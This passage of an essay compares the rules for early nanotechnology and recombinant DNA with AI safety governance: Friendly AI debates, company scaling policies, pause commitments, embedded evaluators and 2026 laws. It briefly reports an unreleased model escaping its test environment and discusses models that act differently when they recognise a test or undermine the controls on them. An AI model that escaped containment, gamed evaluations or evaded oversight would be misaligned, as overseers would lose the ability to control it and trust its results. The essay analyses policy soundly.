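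The government then took over. In 1976 the NIH issued official rules for the research it funded, and compliance became a condition of receiving the money. For most university biologists this was no longer self-regulation in the ordinary sense. The drafters' case is stronger for private companies, many of which submitted to review voluntarily. But Reynolds notes that standard licensing agreements called for compliance, so some companies may have complied for contractual reasons. No funder or licence agreement required compliance with the Foresight Guidelines.

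It is also hard to tell how much danger the NIH Guidelines averted. Reynolds counts the regime as a success partly because the feared epidemics never happened, but he also says the early fears turned out to be exaggerated. If the organisms were never very dangerous, the absence of a disaster is little evidence that similar rules could contain something that was.

Timing was the other major difference. As Lewis points out, papers published in 1972 had already shown how to cut virtually any DNA molecule, so biologists in 1975 were writing rules for experiments they could perform. They could postpone particular experiments, study the organisms involved and relax the rules as they learned more. Dyson found the Foresight Guidelines "a bit too cautious" and told Freitas and Merkle that the Guidelines could also be relaxed with experience, but there were no replicators to learn from. In 2009, Lewis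 still expected self-replicating nanotechnology to be decades away and thought a meeting like Asilomar would be worth considering once it was imminent.

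## Comparisons with AI, from 2001 to today's company policies

In 2001, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity Institute's guidelines on "Friendly AI" to become the equivalent of Foresight's, according to the *Wired* article *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001). Foresight was then looking for organisations to adopt its rules. Yudkowsky was 21 and worked at the institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had written a long treatise on Friendly AI, meaning AI that keeps benefiting people even after it becomes far more capable than they are.

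These were also rules for something nobody could build, and established researchers were unimpressed. One told McCullagh, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought making a machine reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. Drexler, by contrast, endorsed the treatise.

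### Can an inspector check an AI's goals?

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used Foresight's rule on encrypted blueprints as his example of a rule that regulators could enforce. An inspector could fairly easily verify that a developer had encrypted a replicator's blueprint. With more effort, an inspector could look for some of the design features Yudkowsky recommended for AI. But he saw no way to verify that the programmers had avoided rationalising when they taught the AI what was right, or that the AI and its programmers still wanted the same things.

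Yudkowsky compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, code divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who didn't understand modularity would write code that looked modular but wasn't. He doubted that anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a friendly AI. He preferred informal pressure from people free to judge how well a project was doing. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, and trusted them more than a review board or Congress.

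The contrast with nanotechnology is weaker than he suggested. With some ciphers, a copying error in an encrypted blueprint can still produce a working mutant, so a developer could pass the inspection with a replicator that could evolve. In both fields, it is easier to check whether a design has a particular feature than whether it is safe. But an engineer who knows the cipher can work out what an error will do to a blueprint more reliably than anyone can work out an AI's goals from its design.

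Informal pressure also works only if careful projects can keep up with careless ones. Yudkowsky thought they usually could, because he expected friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming effort. The exception was a world with so much computing power that people could create AI by methods such as directed evolution. Safety might then take up most of the work, and a project that "cheated" would finish first. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. Today's companies are uncomfortably close to his exception, because they train their models with vast computing power and a limited understanding of what happens inside them.

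Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected that Yudkowsky had ignored politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas but that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful AIs and choose their values, which would be profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. He wanted a public movement to push elected governments to regulate AI, much as they already regulated cars and household chemicals, with an agency to monitor its development.

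In a reply the next day, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that he was more worried about accidents than about selfish owners. He thought that anyone who tried to build an AI to serve narrow interests would probably not understand enough to make it do even that. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them. He also rejected the idea that government staff could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. But he was concerned with AI that could rapidly improve itself, and he accepted that questions about other AI might be ordinary politics.

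Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard (2003) proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, must start with human happiness as its only goal. The machine would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. The strict version of his plan would allow only a government project to build such machines, while a looser version would also license private projects that accepted inspectors in their design teams and convinced the inspectors that the designs complied.

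The draft had an obvious flaw, since a machine rewarded for happy faces might produce them without improving anyone's life. The speed limit is also out of date, because a single high-end AI chip now exceeds it. But Hibbard was right about who would build the most powerful systems, and AI companies adopted a weaker version of his embedded inspectors in 2026.

### Defending against something more intelligent

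The Foresight drafters came to rely on defences against replicators that other people might build. Kurzweil (2006) thought this could work for nanotechnology, as long as the defence was always more intelligent than the threat. Nanotechnology could protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent systems could protect them from rogue nanotechnology. He could not extend this reasoning to AI, because by definition no defence could be more intelligent than the most intelligent system. He could only suggest building AI within a society that practised openness and democracy, in the hope that the AI would absorb those values, and he admitted that this was not foolproof.

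Kurzweil's argument assumes that one hostile system is ahead of everything else. Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, who both took part in the Monterey workshop, later tried to avoid that situation. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, they and Duettmann proposed that many AI systems with different owners and purposes should hold one another in check, so that none could take over. They thought this more realistic than giving a single dominant system perfect goals. Their plan depends on secure computers, which they doubted companies would adopt voluntarily. Programmers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but companies kept building on insecure foundations because rebuilding was expensive and customers did not punish them for poor security.

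### How a company policy works

AI companies began making formal safety promises in 2023. That July, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would arrange outside testing of their systems before release and protect their models from theft. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Both sets of commitments were voluntary.

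Anthropic published the first version of its responsible scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI calls its equivalent the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

For chemical and biological weapons, for example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's staff test what each model can do. For models that reach the threshold, the company promises filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, controls on who can bypass them, and continual attempts to break its own safeguards. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief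 would need to run a copy. Staff then describe the remaining risk in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

Other thresholds are harder to measure. One covers AI that can do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company reworded this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach an earlier research threshold, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Yudkowsky's worry about inspectors therefore applies to some abilities as well as to goals.

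A threshold can still affect what a company does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that in August 2026 the company had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Another unreleased model had recently escaped its test environment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It also began to rewrite its framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI did not give up Astra, which was in public use by the autumn. Even so, no developer is known to have made a comparable sacrifice to follow the Foresight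 Guidelines.

### The two sets of rules compared

Anthropic does not present its policy as a descendant of the Guidelines, so the similarities between them are no evidence of influence.

| Question | Foresight Guidelines, version 3.7 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules? | Workshop participants and reviewers | The company that builds the models |
| Did the technology exist? | No | Yes, but some rules anticipate stronger models |
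| What triggers a duty? | Designing or making a device that the rules cover | A model reaching a threshold, or a reporting date |
| How do they treat self-replication? | A ban in natural, uncontrolled environments | No separate threshold |
| Who checks? | Nobody named | Company staff, with outside review in some cases |
| Who can change the rules? | The drafters and Foresight | The company's board |
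| What does a breach cost? | Proposed commercial penalties, and legal liability for misuse | An internal investigation and possible public notice |

Foresight had to persuade other organisations to adopt its rules and largely failed. Anthropic avoided that problem by writing rules for itself, but this means the company writes the rules, has to follow them and judges whether it has done so. Its board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, before changing the policy. The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the choice of reviewer. Otherwise, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers models that have reached the research-automation threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the overall risk. Company leaders or the trust decide whether both conditions apply.

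Neither set of rules came from a broad public process. Andrew Maynard co-chaired a US government working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology. In an article he co-wrote for The Conversation, he criticises AI policymakers for consulting mainly company executives and technical experts. He credits the responsible development of ordinary nanotechnology partly to the wide range of people who took part, including many who were not nanotechnology experts. That work dealt mostly with materials already in use, so it is better evidence for consulting widely than for any particular rule about future dangers.

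Self-replication, the main subject of the Guidelines, has become less prominent in Anthropic's policy. The 2023 version included a threshold for "autonomous replication", a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, and reaching it automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered required the stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 has a threshold for AI that could carry out catastrophic sabotage, but no threshold for self-replication.

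The difference exists for a practical reason. AI companies constantly copy their models to serve customers, so a general ban on replication would make no sense. The danger is copies outside the company's control. Stolen weights are useless without powerful computers, so hardware is a little like the artificial vitamins in the Guidelines, except that anyone can rent it. Companies therefore have to guard the weights, as the Guidelines called for developers to guard their designs. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for problems, which resembles the audit trails in the Guidelines.

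The two sets of rules have also developed in opposite directions. Foresight's drafters started with general principles and hoped to make them specific enough for law. Anthropic started with fixed tests and lists of controls, and has replaced many of them with a requirement to make a strong argument that a model is safe. The company found that fixed tests went out of date quickly. Foresight never had this problem because it had nothing to test. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and outsiders will find it harder to show that a company has broken a flexible rule.

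### Do the promises survive competition?

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some demanding measures, including a high standard of security for model weights, became industry-wide recommendations, although Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

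Anthropic gives competition as its reason for withdrawing an earlier promise. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do leading safety research. Foresight's drafters had made a similar argument against bans and strict treaties. In the guidelines, they also applied it to their own rules, warning that later versions must not become so strict that they drove research underground and left compliant countries weaker.

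Anthropic still promises to delay a model that reaches the research-automation threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest. The company says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

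Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and he favoured the new reports and the move towards outside review. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that almost every Anthropic employee they had asked, except Karnofsky, had described the policy as an explicit commitment. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises from AI companies worthless.

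Less dramatic lapses had already led to looser rules. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some tests without updating the policy, and left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Some tests were also not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. The company judged these lapses to pose minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Staff said the short interval led to rushed work, so the changes may have been sensible, but the company was judging its own compliance and rewriting rules it had failed to meet. Its account is at least more useful than a Foresight scorecard, because it lists specific failures that outsiders can assess.

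Supporters see company policies as a way to develop standards that governments can later enforce. Jacobstein similarly thought that the quality of later controls on nanotechnology would depend partly on how well voluntary ones worked. Anthropic says that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, probably through regulation. In a policy statement, OpenAI promises to work on voluntary industry standards "with or without government support" and on international rules for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

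The critics' best evidence is that Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment on the grounds that it could not sustain the commitment alone. OpenAI's pause in August shows that companies sometimes pause despite competition. But OpenAI acted after a serious incident, and a company may find it easier to justify a temporary pause than to keep a standing promise that could stop it for as long as its rivals continue.

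### Outside assessors

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. In October, Anthropic gave this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do damage while only the company uses it, or behave better because it recognises a test. Apollo sells monitoring tools and carries out evaluations, so it has an interest in wider access, but its point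 about timing is sound whoever does the testing.

OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will study training, testing and use inside OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

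NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot's access much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but he praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly what it could and could not examine, which should help readers judge how much to rely on its findings.

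The Guidelines never had inspectors, so the assessors of 2026 are a substantial advance on them. These assessors can publish criticism but cannot stop a model, so they still fall well short of Hibbard's plan, under which designers had to convince the inspectors or lose their licence.

### What the law now backs

Some practices that began as voluntary now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. In the European Union, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that spends billions on computing, a fine of 3% of turnover would be a much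 stronger deterrent than one of $1 million.

The companies have kept their legal duties apart from their own policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses California's law in separate compliance documents. A promise made only in a voluntary policy may therefore have no legal backing, and that could include Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model when the company has a clear lead.
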